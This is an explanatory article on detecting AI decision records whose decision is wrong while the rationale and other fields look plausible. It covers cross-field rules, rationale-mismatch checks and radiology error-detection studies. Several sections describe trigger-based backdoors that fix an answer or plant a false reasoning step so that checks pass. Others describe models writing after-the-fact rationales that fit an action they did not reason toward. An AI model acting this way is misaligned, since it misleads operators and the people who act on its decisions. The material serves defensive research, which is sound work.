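# Detecting manipulations that change only the decision while leaving everything else plausible

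## What it means for only the decision to be wrong

An AI model that inspects equipment, screens applications or reads medical scans often produces a record containing a description of the case, structured fields such as measurements and a severity grade, the decision, and the reasons for it. A person or another program then acts on the decision. A *decision-only failure* is a record whose decision is wrong while its description, format and stated reasons look normal. An attack on the system, later tampering with the record, or a software bug can cause one.

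Take an invented inspection record for a pump:

- Pressure: 9.1 bar
- Limit: 8.0 bar
- Rationale: pressure exceeds the limit
- Decision: continue operation

Suppose the site requires any pump above its limit to stop, so the right decision was "stop operation". The *supporting fields* are everything in the record except the decision, and the *rationale* is the system's stated reasons, in whatever form. Here every supporting field is correct, and only the decision, which the pump's controller acts on, is wrong.

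How easily anyone notices depends a good deal on the rationale, which could have come in other versions beside the same wrong decision:

| Version | Rationale | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting | "Pressure exceeds the limit." | Stop |
| Silent | "Pressure read at the outlet gauge and compared with the limit." | Either |
| Adapted | "The reading is a short start-up peak, so the pump can keep running." | Continue |

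Only the contradicting rationale leaves a visible conflict with the decision, and even that conflict needs a little outside knowledge. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave in their responses, has a strict definition of contradiction: two claims about the same thing, under the same conditions, that cannot both be true, with neither withdrawn. A derivation that obtains x = 3, verifies it and then gives x = 5 as the answer qualifies. "Pressure exceeds the limit" and "continue operation" do not quite qualify on their own. They collide only for a reader who knows the rule about stopping. The silent rationale gives that reader nothing to compare with the decision, and the adapted one agrees with it. (The two pressure figures still conflict with the decision in all three versions, but plenty of records contain no such convenient pair of numbers.)

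An adapted rationale marks the boundary of the subject, because the decision is no longer the only thing wrong. It still matters here because systems can produce after-the-fact reasons without any attacker. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) studied populations of language-model agents. In its experiments, software sampled each agent's action independently of the answer the agent had just argued for. Across 92,874 decisions by honest agents whose rationales were visible to others, the sampled action differed from the argued one 27.2% of the time, and the software discarded those rationales. For 11.0% of all the decisions, roughly 10,000, the model then wrote a new rationale to fit the action, so a reader would have found no conflict between the two. The other 16.2% had no rationale. These figures don't measure whether the actions were good.

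Researchers have several names for close variants. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, uses "reasoning reversal" for reasoning that reaches one conclusion while the answer gives another, and *CLARity* (2025) uses "dissociated answer" for much the same thing. Both are contradicting rationales. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAY THE SAME, ACT DIFFERENTLY*, use "rationale-preserving action divergence" in their study of vision-language-action models, which read images and text and output physical actions, such as driving. The text these models produce can stay word for word the same while the action changes. An "explanation-preserving attack" targets classifiers that explain their predictions by highlighting part of the input. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, showed that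 a prediction can change while the highlighting stays plausible. The worry is older than written rationales. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) cites earlier work on changing a classifier's label without changing its explanation, and notes that this matters when people use the explanation to validate the decision.

### Plausible and faithful rationales

Language models often write step-by-step text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is one form of rationale, and it may not record how the model reached its decision. A rationale is *plausible* if it reads like a good reason, but it is *faithful* only if it reflects what actually produced the decision.

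*Recon* (2026), a paper on modelling why users act as they do, gives the example of someone who orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" are both consistent with the order, but only the second explains why the person did not order water. Many explanations fit any one action, so an explanation written to fit the action may have little to do with its cause. The thirst explanation is also a silent rationale in the sense used above, because it fits ordering water equally well.

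Researchers have measured this gap in recent models. In one experiment in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), they raised a probability stated in the case and asked for a new decision. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the increase in 92–97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. A model may notice a factor and reasonably judge that it doesn't change the decision. But the same experiments also found rationales that omitted variables that did change the decision.

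Faithfulness is hard to establish from a finished record. As Santano explains, testing it takes an intervention, such as planting a hint or altering the input, and measuring what changes. Consistency, a weaker property, requires only that the reasoning lead to the answer, and anyone can judge it from the text alone. An adapted rationale is consistent but may be entirely unfaithful. The contradicting rationale in the pump record cannot be a faithful account of the decision, since excess pressure is no reason to continue, yet it is the most useful of the three for finding the error.

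### Where the decision can go wrong

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals. Decision-only failures can also come from bugs, which involve no attacker, so it is simpler to classify them by the four places they can occur: the input, the trained model, the step from reasoning to answer, and the software that reads the answer.

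A system can reason soundly from a false input. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found translation errors in a widely used set of school mathematics problems. One English question asked how many girls were *not* in the girl scouts, while its German version asked how many were. A model that answers the German question properly gets the wrong number, even though its working is correct. The equivalent for the pump is a gauge that transmits 7.1 bar instead of 9.1. The pressure field, the rationale and the decision would all agree, and only a comparison with the gauge itself would reveal the fault. Other disturbances of the input change the decision but not the text, as happens in the driving models.

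**The trained model.** A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the *trigger*, is in the input. The model otherwise behaves normally, and *Unreal Thinking* (2026) treats this conditional change as the defining property. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors in reasoning models, describes one kind that leaves the intermediate reasoning steps uncorrupted and ties the trigger directly to the output. An inspection model with such a backdoor might decide correctly for every pump except those at a site with a particular code, for which it always returns "continue operation". A test set without that code would not reveal the backdoor.

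Sometimes a model's reasoning reaches the right conclusion and the model then gives a different answer, even without an attack. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that listened to a recording, wrote in its reasoning that something "rings three times", and then answered 2. Ordinary training can make such mismatches more common. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), Jia, Zhang and Jiang trained a seven-billion-parameter image-and-text model with a standard method that rewards correct final answers and ignores the reasoning. Between training steps 60 and 140, the share of responses whose reasoning did not support the answer rose from 6% to 19%.

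Some of those mismatches were not decision-only failures. In an example from Jia and colleagues, the reasoning arrives at −11 but the final answer is 10, which the training reward counts as correct. By the end of training, about a third of the mismatched responses had correct answers. A conflict between rationale and decision therefore shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one.

Santano also found conflicts in ordinary transcripts from safety evaluations of three models. Between 0% and 26% of transcripts were inconsistent, depending on the model and the task. The share was generally higher when the model had to answer with a single letter than when it could answer at length. The count also includes transcripts whose reasoning was missing, confused or too thin to support the answer, so the rate of outright reversals must be lower.

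A program usually extracts the decision from the model's text, and it can misread a correct answer. For example, a script written for English number formats would read the French "2.000", which means two thousand, as 2.

An attack and an accident at any of these places can leave the same record. *DICE* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built around Jev, a commercial *decision model* that returns a choice, a score or a probability but no rationale. After the system extracted the expiry date from a credential, the researchers moved it by at most five days. Jev judged the altered facts correctly, and the system approved all six people it should have refused. The study was small and synthetic, and the researchers had searched for date changes that would work. But a poor scan of the same document could produce the same wrong date, and the extracted data would not show whether the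 cause was an attack or a bad scan.

Similar accidents also happen in large commercial systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next word from consideration while its Claude models were generating text. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. The company's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake later in its response. Anthropic does not report that the bug reversed any decisions, but when a decision field holds a single word, the model has no later text in which to correct a mistake.

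The cause of a wrong decision matters when judging a check. Unlike a bug, an attacker can study the checks in place and choose which pumps to target, so a check that does well on accidental faults may still fail against a deliberate attack.

### Why the usual safeguards pass the record

Format validation is the most common automatic safeguard. Developers write a schema, which lists the fields a record must contain and the type of value each must hold, and software rejects any record that does not conform. "Continue operation" and "stop operation" are both permitted values, so the pump record passes with either one. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models source texts, questions and schemas, and compared every returned value with a verified answer. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, produced records that passed the schema 99.3% of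 the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct. The marking was strict ("United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American"), so some of the gap comes from wording, but much of it comes from ordinary errors that a schema cannot detect.

One of their test records has the same structure as the pump's. It concerns whether two film directors share a nationality, and its six required fields are each director's name and nationality, a true-or-false answer and the reasoning. One director is American and the other Italian. A record with "true" as the answer and every other field correct would be valid under the schema. Averaged over fields, it would score 83% (five of six), although the only field that answers the question is wrong.

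Fluency scoring does no better. It measures how natural and coherent a text is, and in a decision-only failure the model may well have been working normally up to the decision, so there is no reason for the text to score lower than usual. The decision adds a word or two, and the wrong words are as grammatical as the right ones. Scores based on shared wording have a similar weakness. Singh and colleagues report one that gives partial credit for overlapping words, so "continue operation" would earn half marks where the correct answer was "stop operation".

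A person reading quickly sees the same intact parts, including a sensible description, real measurements and a reason in good technical English, and may never compare them with the decision in the last line. Reading more slowly would help if the rationale contradicts the decision, but if the rationale doesn't address the decision or has been adapted to fit it, studying it won't reveal the error.

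### Checks and their error rates

Checks for this failure have to test the decision itself. A *cross-field check* tests whether the decision is compatible with the other fields of the same record. "Continue operation" fails this check because 9.1 is above 8.0. A *mismatch check* tests whether the accompanying rationale supports the decision. A *counterfactual probe* deliberately changes the input or the rationale and tests whether the decision responds as it should, for instance by lowering the pressure to 5 bar and then raising it again. A *second decision* is made separately and compared with the original.

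Two numbers describe how well any of these works. The *detection rate* is the share of corrupted records that the check flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound records that it flags. Neither number reveals how much to trust an alarm. That also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all records that are corrupted. With detection rate d, false alarm rate f and base rate b, the share of alarms that are genuine is

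d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

An example in the University of Texas at Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* applies directly here. Suppose that 1% of records are corrupted, and that a check flags 90% of the corrupted records and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 records, the check flags 90 of the 100 corrupted ones and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones, so about 92% of its alarms are false.

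In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson used the same arithmetic to argue that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in detecting computer break-ins. The argument also applies to decision-only failures, which are presumably rare in most working systems. If one record in 1,000 is corrupted, the check just described produces 9 genuine alarms and 999 false ones in every 10,000 records. Raising its detection rate to 100% would add only one genuine alarm. At the original detection rate, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be genuine.

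## Checking the decision against the other fields of the record

For a cross-field check, people who know the subject write rules about which values may appear together, and software flags any record that breaks one. A person or another program then has to work out which field is wrong, which is the hard part. Statisticians were working on this problem decades before language models existed, because survey forms contained impossible combinations of answers, such as a married twelve-year-old.

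### Finding the faulty field

Fellegi and Holt published the best-known method in 1976, in a paper that the United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994) reprints in full. Most automatic correction of official statistics still builds on it, according to *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* (2016). Fellegi and Holt distinguish checks on a single field (age must not be negative) from checks on several fields together (anyone under 15 must be single). The single-field checks follow directly from the questionnaire, but the combined ones require someone who knows the subject.

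Every rule, however complicated, is rewritten as a list of forbidden combinations. For example, suppose that anyone who is 15 or younger, or in elementary school, must be single and cannot be the head of a household. This rule becomes four forbidden pairs: 15 or younger and head, 15 or younger and not single, in elementary school and head, in elementary school and not single. A record fails if it contains any of them. Because each pair is a separate rule, experts can add or remove one without reprogramming the rest.

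To see the method at work, suppose the pump record also has a severity field, correctly graded "high", and that the site's engineers write two rules:

- **Grading rule:** a pressure above the limit may not appear with any severity except "high".
- **Stopping rule:** severity "high" may not appear with "continue operation".

The record (9.1 bar, limit 8.0 bar, severity high, continue operation) satisfies the grading rule but breaks the stopping rule. The stopping rule involves only the severity and the decision, so either might be wrong. But changing the severity to "low" would break the grading rule. Together, the two rules imply that a pressure above the limit may not appear with "continue operation", whatever the severity. The record also breaks this third rule, the *pressure rule*.

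Fellegi and Holt give a procedure that generates all the implied rules needed to choose which fields to change. Once these are added to the original rules, the task is to find the smallest set of fields that includes at least one field from every broken rule. They prove that these fields can always be given new values that satisfy all the rules, with the rest of the record unchanged.

For the pump, the broken rules cover {severity, decision} and {pressure, limit, decision}. Only the decision is in both, so the method selects it. Any explanation that leaves the decision alone needs two errors, one in the severity and one in the pressure or the limit. Small changes to the record give quite different results:

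| Record with "continue operation" | Broken rules | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|
| Severity "high" | Stopping, pressure | Decision |
| No severity field | Pressure | Pressure, limit or decision |
| Severity "low" | Grading, pressure | Pressure or limit |

The pump record first appeared without a severity field. In that form, it has one conflict among three fields and no basis for choosing which to change. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* describes a common refinement that gives each field a confidence weight and looks for the repair with the lowest total weight. Engineers who trust the gauge more than the model could give the decision the lowest weight. The method would then select the decision as the field to change every time, including when the gauge was broken.

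When the severity is "low", the method selects a field that is correct. Fellegi and Holt defend changing as few fields as possible partly because errors are rare, so one error is more likely than two. That assumption suits a decision-only failure very well, but it fails if a bug or an attacker also changes the severity.

An experiment at Spain's national statistics institute, in the same United Nations volume, shows how much error correction depends on the overlap between fields. The researchers planted random errors in a file of 81,360 records and ran repair software based on the Fellegi-Holt method. One field that overlapped heavily with others had 6,504 errors, and the software changed 6,495 of its values. Another field had 6,620 errors but was only partially related to one or two others. The software changed 1,832 of its values, and the researchers found no improvement in the field's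 quality.

The overlapping fields must also come from separate sources. If software computes the severity from the pressure reading, the two fields are one piece of evidence, and a gauge stuck at 9.1 bar would produce both. The method would then select the decision even if "continue" was right. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) measured a similar problem in reverse engineering, the study of compiled programs to learn what they do. The software tested accepted a claim about a program once enough pieces of evidence supported it. When several pieces came from the same place in the program, it accepted 23 of 40 false claims. When changed to count evidence with a shared origin only once, it accepted none of the false claims and still accepted all 40 claims that had proper support.

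Fellegi and Holt preferred to go back to the original form, or to the person who filled it in, where feasible. For a pump, that means reading the gauge again. Automatic repair made sense for surveys because statisticians need usable totals and can't telephone everyone. A pump controller acts on one record at a time, so it is probably better to hold a flagged record for a second look than to let the method rewrite the decision in it.

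### A permitted value and a correct one

The single-field checks in this scheme work like a schema, which accepts both "stop" and "continue" whatever the pressure. Content checks differ because which decisions they accept depends on the other values in the record. In the part of Santos-Grueiro's study that used real analysis tools, for example, all 688 model responses had a valid format, but 32 of them repeated a false claim about the program.

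Software that tidies records can destroy the evidence a cross-field check needs. In *HIVE*, Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026) trained a system to detect false answers from language models, using labels produced by another model. Each label came with an error type and a quotation of the suspect words. Where the label was "correct", their software set the type to "none" and deleted the quotation. That is sensible for training data, but in a working system a cross-field check should flag any record labelled "correct" that still quotes a suspect passage, so the check should run before any such cleaning.

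### When the other fields are text

The rules compare values, but many records are mostly prose. Before the pressure rule can run on "outlet gauge a little over nine, limit eight", a program has to extract the two numbers. An extraction mistake can make the rule report a false conflict or miss a real one.

Radiology offers the best measurements of how this works in practice. A radiologist's report normally has a findings section, which describes the images, and a short impression or conclusion, which serves as the decision because the treating doctor is likely to act on it. Most impressions can't be derived from the other fields by a simple formula, but a few can. For example, *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) instructs its model that the overall BI-RADS score, which grades how suspicious breast imaging findings are, should equal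 the more severe of the ultrasound and mammogram scores.

In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) built a test very close to a decision-only failure. They took 3,000 cancer-scan reports from Oxford hospitals and made 8,500 altered copies, changing only the conclusion. In some copies they swapped left and right or changed the site or severity of the disease. In others they replaced the whole conclusion with one of the opposite disease status or one from another report. The checks then classified each conclusion as consistent or inconsistent with the findings.

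| Check | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Genuine share of alarms at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording between sections | 20.1% | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Keyword rules | 45.0% | 10.7% | 4% |
| Best prompted language model (Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters) | 84.6% | 14.2% | 6% |
| Small model trained on such reports (15 million parameters) | 94.7% | 5.8% | 14% |

The last column is calculated by putting the measured rates into the base-rate formula. If one report in a hundred had a corrupted conclusion, even the best of these checks would produce about six false alarms for each correct one.

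The keyword rules, the closest thing here to a classic cross-field check, did badly. They caught 53% of left-right swaps, perhaps because findings often mention both sides of the body, and 11% of changes that reversed whether the patient had disease at all. A rule about disease status needs a program that can identify it from a sentence, and Warr and colleagues had built one for another part of their study. It compared each conclusion with 22 standard phrases for "no disease found" and agreed with human readers 91% of the time. Their sample deliberately included borderline wording, so the error rate on ordinary reports may be lower than 9%, but it would still matter in a system where real errors affect only one report in a hundred.

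The trained model avoids separate extraction by reading both sections and estimating directly whether they agree. However, when the researchers removed particular pairs of severity words from the planted errors used in training, detection of errors with those words fell by 1.5 to 24.5 percentage points. They also found seven test reports that doctors had later corrected. The best specialised model caught four of them, all left-right errors. It missed the one in which the author had left out a negation, which can reverse a conclusion. Seven reports are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they contain the only natural errors in the study.

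Prompted models were sensitive to trivial changes in the instructions. Listing the "false" option before the "true" one raised the false alarm rate of Google's Gemma 3 from 16% to 71%.

A recommendation is even closer to a decision. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) planted recommendations that contradicted the findings, such as an urgent scan after a normal result. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, detected an error in 72% of the altered CT reports, 80% of the MRI reports and 85% of the X-ray reports. When the impression was inconsistent with the findings, the rates were 88.5%, 71% and 75%. The model detected far fewer physically impossible statements, such as "metal calcifications", with rates of 46% for CT and 34% for MRI. Noticing these takes medical knowledge, and comparing two parts of the report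 doesn't help. Every report in the test contained an error, so the study couldn't measure a false alarm rate, and a check that flagged every report would have scored 100%.

### Results on real reports

Planted errors make checks look better than they are. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025) that planted errors raise the base rate, which inflates the share of alarms that are genuine, and that they may not resemble real mistakes. In the published version of the study, *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026), they ran OpenAI's o3 on 1,000 hospital reports with no planted errors. With a single prompt, o3 flagged 191 reports, and doctors confirmed an error in 12 of them (6.3%).

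Many of the false alarms came from misreading the structure of the report. Two legitimate dates for earlier scans were mistaken for a contradiction, as were "no masses" in the pelvic cavity and tumours in the pelvic bones, though both can be true. The researchers therefore split the work into three steps. A cheap model removed everything except the findings and impression, o3 listed possible errors, and a separate request to o3 re-examined each one. This version flagged 88 reports, and 14 of them (15.9%) had real errors. Doctors reviewed only the flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors either version missed.

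A much larger study had far better results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, had two senior radiologists check 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming for errors, without seeing any model's output. They found errors in 4.6% of the reports. Alibaba's Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct.

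Most of the difference between the two studies comes from false alarms. The Kunming figures imply that Qwen3 wrongly flagged about 0.5% of error-free reports, while the three-step version of o3 wrongly flagged roughly 7.5%. Errors were also more common in the Kunming reports, which helped Qwen3's result. The studies used different languages and models, and the Kunming errors included misspellings and misnumbered items, which are easy to recognise. Qwen3 caught 93% of direct contradictions between description and impression, the category that matters most here, and 75% of the cases it put in that category belonged there. Some of the other 25% may be matters of opinion, since the two radiologists' agreement on which reports contained errors was 79% before they discussed their differences.

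Small tests give poor estimates of the false alarm rate. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, several models made one false alarm in 80 analyses, but those analyses covered only 20 error-free reports.

None of these checks can find an error that runs through the whole report. If the radiologist overlooked a tumour, the findings and the impression will agree that there is none. Finding that kind of error requires comparing the report with its source. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes RAD-LINTER, a model that compares a report with evidence from the image. It flagged 97.7% of 262 inconsistent items and 0.6% of 262 consistent ones. A control that used only broad clues from the report and the image got 75.6% of all items right, compared with 50% for guessing, so part of the task didn't require a detailed comparison.

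### Building the report from checked fields

A check on the decision field protects only people and programs that read that field. Suppose a rule catches the pump error and the site's software corrects the decision to "stop operation". If the record also has a free-text summary that ends "safe to keep running", a supervisor who reads the summary will still get the wrong decision.

Santos-Grueiro found this happening in the reverse-engineering system, where a language model drafted claims about a program and cited evidence for each, and fixed rules then decided whether the evidence was sufficient. The draft also had a free-text answer field, which the rules did not cover. In 32 test cases, the evidence for a false claim came from a single origin. The rules correctly marked the claim as insufficiently supported in all 32 cases, but the free-text answer still repeated it each time.

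The remedy was to stop showing that text. A simple program, with no language model in it, now writes the final report using only claims the rules have processed, and gives each claim the status the rules assigned. All 480 reports from tests that combined several analysis tools matched the rules' decisions, as did all 384 from tests that used one tool at a time. Claims with too little support can stay in the report as hypotheses, so the analyst still sees them.

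A matching report can still be wrong, because a report built from checked claims would include any false claims the rules accepted. On programs that nobody had manipulated, the rules accepted the false claim in 6 of 32 cases. For the pump, the same approach would print "Pressure 9.1 bar, limit 8.0 bar, severity high: stop operation" from a template. The report would omit anything the model noticed that has no field, such as an unusual noise, unless the designers add one. Keeping the model's free-form reasons would require a different kind of check, one that compares them with the decision.

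### How much the rules can cover

For any record, the rules and the supporting fields together determine which decisions are permitted. (Fellegi and Holt use the same calculation to choose replacement values.) If only one is permitted, any other decision breaks a rule. If two or more are permitted, the check cannot detect a swap between them.

At 9.1 bar the pump rules permit only "stop operation". At 6 bar with severity "low" they permit either stopping or continuing, so the check misses a wrong "stop". The engineers could add a rule that a pump below its limit must continue, but it would flag every pump stopped for a leak or planned maintenance. They could add fields for those reasons and for later exceptions, but each addition would widen the coverage only a little and could cause more false alarms.

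A rule can check text only if the writer mentioned the relevant detail. In Warr and colleagues' training reports, 56% of conclusions included the word "left" or "right", 52% had one of the listed severity terms and 48% had one of the listed site terms. A left-right rule therefore could not check 44% of the conclusions. Rules also fail when the supporting field is itself false. In the *DICE* experiment, the altered expiry dates agreed with the approvals, so a rule comparing the two would have passed all six people.

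If the other fields fully determine the decision, a short program could make it and there would be little need for a model. Organisations are more likely to use models where written rules don't determine the decision. In a loan application, for example, a cross-field check can catch an approval above the legal maximum, but it can't tell good approvals from bad ones among applications that meet every formal condition. When a model returns only a choice, there is even less to check, because its output has no other fields to compare.

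## Checking whether the stated reasons support the decision

A mismatch check compares the rationale with the decision. It doesn't need a list of forbidden combinations, so it can cover cases that no engineer wrote a rule for.

There are two ways to design the check. In the *joint design*, a person or a model reads the rationale and the decision together and labels the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear. In the *hidden-decision design*, software removes the decision, and the checker infers from the rationale alone what the decision must have been. The software then compares the inferred decision with the real one. For the three versions of the pump's rationale, a good checker should give these results:

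| Rationale beside "continue operation" | Joint design | Hidden-decision design |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting: "Pressure exceeds the limit." | Contradictory | Infers "stop" |
| Silent: "Pressure read at the outlet gauge and compared with the limit." | Unclear | Can't tell |
| Adapted: "The reading is a short start-up peak, so the pump can keep running." | Consistent | Infers "continue" |

Both designs catch the contradicting rationale and pass the adapted one. Whether they catch the silent rationale depends on how operators treat "unclear" and "can't tell". Counting these as alarms will also flag sound records that have thin explanations, but ignoring them will miss the error.

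A joint checker sees the decision, so it may read an ambiguous rationale as supporting that decision. Hiding the decision prevents this only if the rationale doesn't state it. The adapted rationale above ends with "so the pump can keep running", and a checker can copy that conclusion without assessing the reason before it.

### Entailment models and language-model checkers

An *entailment model* is a classifier that takes two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates how likely the premise is to imply the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither. In the joint design, the premise is the rationale and the hypothesis is the decision written as a sentence, such as "The pump should continue operating." In the hidden-decision design, software tries each possible decision as the hypothesis and selects the one that the rationale is most likely to imply.

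These models are usually small and take little compute to run, but they have only general knowledge, so the premise would also have to include the site's rule about stopping.

A general-purpose language model can do the same job from written instructions. The instructions can include the site's rules, allow an "unclear" label and have the model identify the conflicting words. But the results are sensitive to how the instructions are phrased. Warr and colleagues found that changing the order of two options sharply changed the false alarm rate.

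The instructions should also tell the checker not to judge whether the decision is correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) did this when testing five language models. Each model read a requirement and a short program, answered yes or no to whether the program met the requirement, and explained its answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled each pair of answer and explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear, without judging whether the program worked.

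If a checker solves the case itself, an investigator can't tell whether an alarm means that the rationale conflicts with the decision or that the checker's own answer conflicts with both. The checker would also add its own mistakes. When GPT-4o reviewed programs in one benchmark and had to explain its answers, it rejected 58.5% of the correct ones. A checker with the same judgement would raise alarms on many sound reviews. An independent opinion on the case is valuable, but it is a second decision and is easier to interpret when kept separate.

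### Chain-of-Scrutiny and adapted reasoning

Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) introduced an early version of the mismatch check in *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, for people who use a language model over the internet and can't inspect its inner workings. It targets backdoors that make the model give a fixed answer whenever the trigger is present, such as option C to every multiple-choice question. Because the trigger leads straight to the answer, there may be no reasoning that supports it.

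The user asks the model the question again, with a worked example of careful reasoning. The example restates the question, examines every option, and then reaches a conclusion. If the model follows this pattern, its new reasoning may rule out C and support A, which conflicts with the original answer. Because the method obtains a rationale afterwards, the original record doesn't need to include one.

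The method raises an alarm if any of three things happens:

- the new answer differs from the original one;
- the reasoning mentions a trigger or a special rule;
- the reasoning contradicts the original answer.

Only the last of these is a mismatch check. Comparing the two answers amounts to making a second decision, so the method's overall results don't show how well the mismatch check works by itself.

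Li and colleagues report stronger results with the worked example than without it, and greater benefits for more capable models. When they only asked models to explain their decisions, they detected about 30% of the inputs containing a trigger. With a standard request to think step by step, they detected over 60% on GPT-3.5 but between 10% and 40% on the other models, which followed the attacker's rule more strictly. All the models they tested are now old.

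Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, object that the method fails when corrupted reasoning agrees with the corrupted answer. Some backdoors add a false step to the reasoning, and the wrong answer follows from it. In the pump record, the added step might be "this model's limit is now 10 bar". Continuing at 9.1 bar would then follow logically, and a checker would find no conflict. Asking the model to reason again may not help, since the trigger is still in the input and can produce the same false step.

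The objection applies to every mismatch check, because it follows from what such a check compares. Truong and Le's alternative is to train the model to recognise and ignore suspicious passages in its input. That requires access to the model's internal parameters, which the users Li and colleagues had in mind don't have.

### Recovering a hidden decision

The hidden-decision design depends on how reliably a reader can recover a decision from the reasons for it. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured this for *judge models*, which are language models that compare other models' responses. Human annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each of five criteria, such as truthfulness and safety, they chose response A, response B or a tie and wrote down their reasons. Twelve judge models then did the same task.

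An entailment model estimated which of three sentences each rationale implied: that A was better, that B was better, or that they were equally good. For the human rationales, the inferred verdict matched the annotator's verdict 82.7% of the time, with the three verdicts weighted equally. The annotators presumably wrote reasons that fitted their choices, so most of the other 17% were probably the entailment model's errors. In a smaller test, the researchers read 75 human rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu with the verdict hidden, and inferred it correctly for 99% of them.

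We can use these figures to estimate how well the design would catch a swapped verdict. Suppose a reader has probability r of recovering the verdict that a rationale was written to support. On a sound record, the check raises a false alarm whenever the reader fails, so the false alarm rate is 1 − r. If a fault swaps the verdict after the rationale is written, a reader who recovers the original verdict will notice the conflict, so the detection rate is at least r.

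| Reader and rationale | Detection rate (at least) | False alarm rate | Genuine share of alarms at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reading human rationales | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| People reading judge models' rationales | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Entailment model reading human rationales | 83% | 17% | 5% |
| Entailment model reading judge models' rationales | 79% | 21% | 4% |

The rates for judge models come from rationales for verdicts that matched the human annotator's. "Can't tell" counts as an alarm, and the last column uses the minimum detection rate. Nobody swapped any verdicts in this study, so these figures are estimates of what would happen if someone did.

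The top row is probably too optimistic for everyday records. It is based on only 75 rationales, and the annotators had instructions to avoid vague reasons. The readers also knew their task was to infer a verdict, whereas people reading a record for other purposes can overlook a swapped decision.

The entailment model did worse on rationales written by the judge models, agreeing with human readers on 72% of 390. In 40 of the 109 disagreements, it chose a tie where the readers saw a preference. In 30 it confused A with B, and in another 30 the readers had marked the rationale "can't tell".

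Agreement also varied greatly between judges, from 54% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though each figure is based on only 24 to 39 rationales. If one judge appears less consistent than another, its writing may just be harder for the checker to follow.

The entailment model's accuracy also varied by language: it recovered 81% to 88% of the human verdicts in six languages but only 56% in Yoruba. It chose A for all 13 Yoruba rationales that said B was best in every respect. Mikhailov and colleagues excluded Yoruba from their consistency results. Anyone deploying such a check would need to test it on sound records in each language the system uses.

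Ignoring the entailment model's low-confidence predictions would reduce these errors but leave more than half the records unchecked. When the model's highest probability was at least 0.5, its predictions matched the human readers' judgments on 83.6% of the judge models' rationales, compared with 60.5% when it was lower. Only about 44% of the judges' rationales reached that threshold.

### When the rationale states the verdict

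Many rationales state their own conclusion, which can make the hidden-decision design look better than it is. Mikhailov and colleagues tested this by deleting every sentence with a word such as "better", "preferred" or "equally". The deletions changed 28% of the rationales and left some almost empty. Among judge rationales that still had text, the entailment model recovered the judge's verdict from 64.3%, down from 70.7% before the deletions. The model had therefore relied partly on stated conclusions, but in most cases it could still infer the verdict from what remained.

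This kind of deletion can go wrong. In one example, a judge compared two responses about the unique selling points of survey software and preferred response B. The judge's first sentence said that B was better and explained why, and the second criticised A for confusing general benefits with unique ones. Given the full text, the entailment model assigned "B is better" a probability of 0.99.

After the deletion, only the criticism of A remained. The probabilities for all three verdicts were close to zero, and software that always took the highest one selected A. A working check would have raised a false alarm here, unless it could answer "can't tell" without that counting as a mismatch.

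### Wrong decisions with matching reasons

The estimates for swapped verdicts assume that the rationale was written for a different verdict, which was usually not true of the judge models' own mistakes. The judges in these tests wrote their reasons before giving a verdict, so when they misjudged a response, their reasons usually supported the wrong verdict.

People who read only a judge's rationale inferred the judge's verdict 87% of the time when it disagreed with the human annotator's and 85% of the time when it agreed. In the cases of disagreement, they inferred the annotator's verdict only 2% of the time, and most of their remaining answers were "can't tell". If these readers flagged every rationale that didn't lead them to the judge's verdict, they would flag about 13% of wrong verdicts and 15% of right ones, so a flag would not help identify wrong verdicts.

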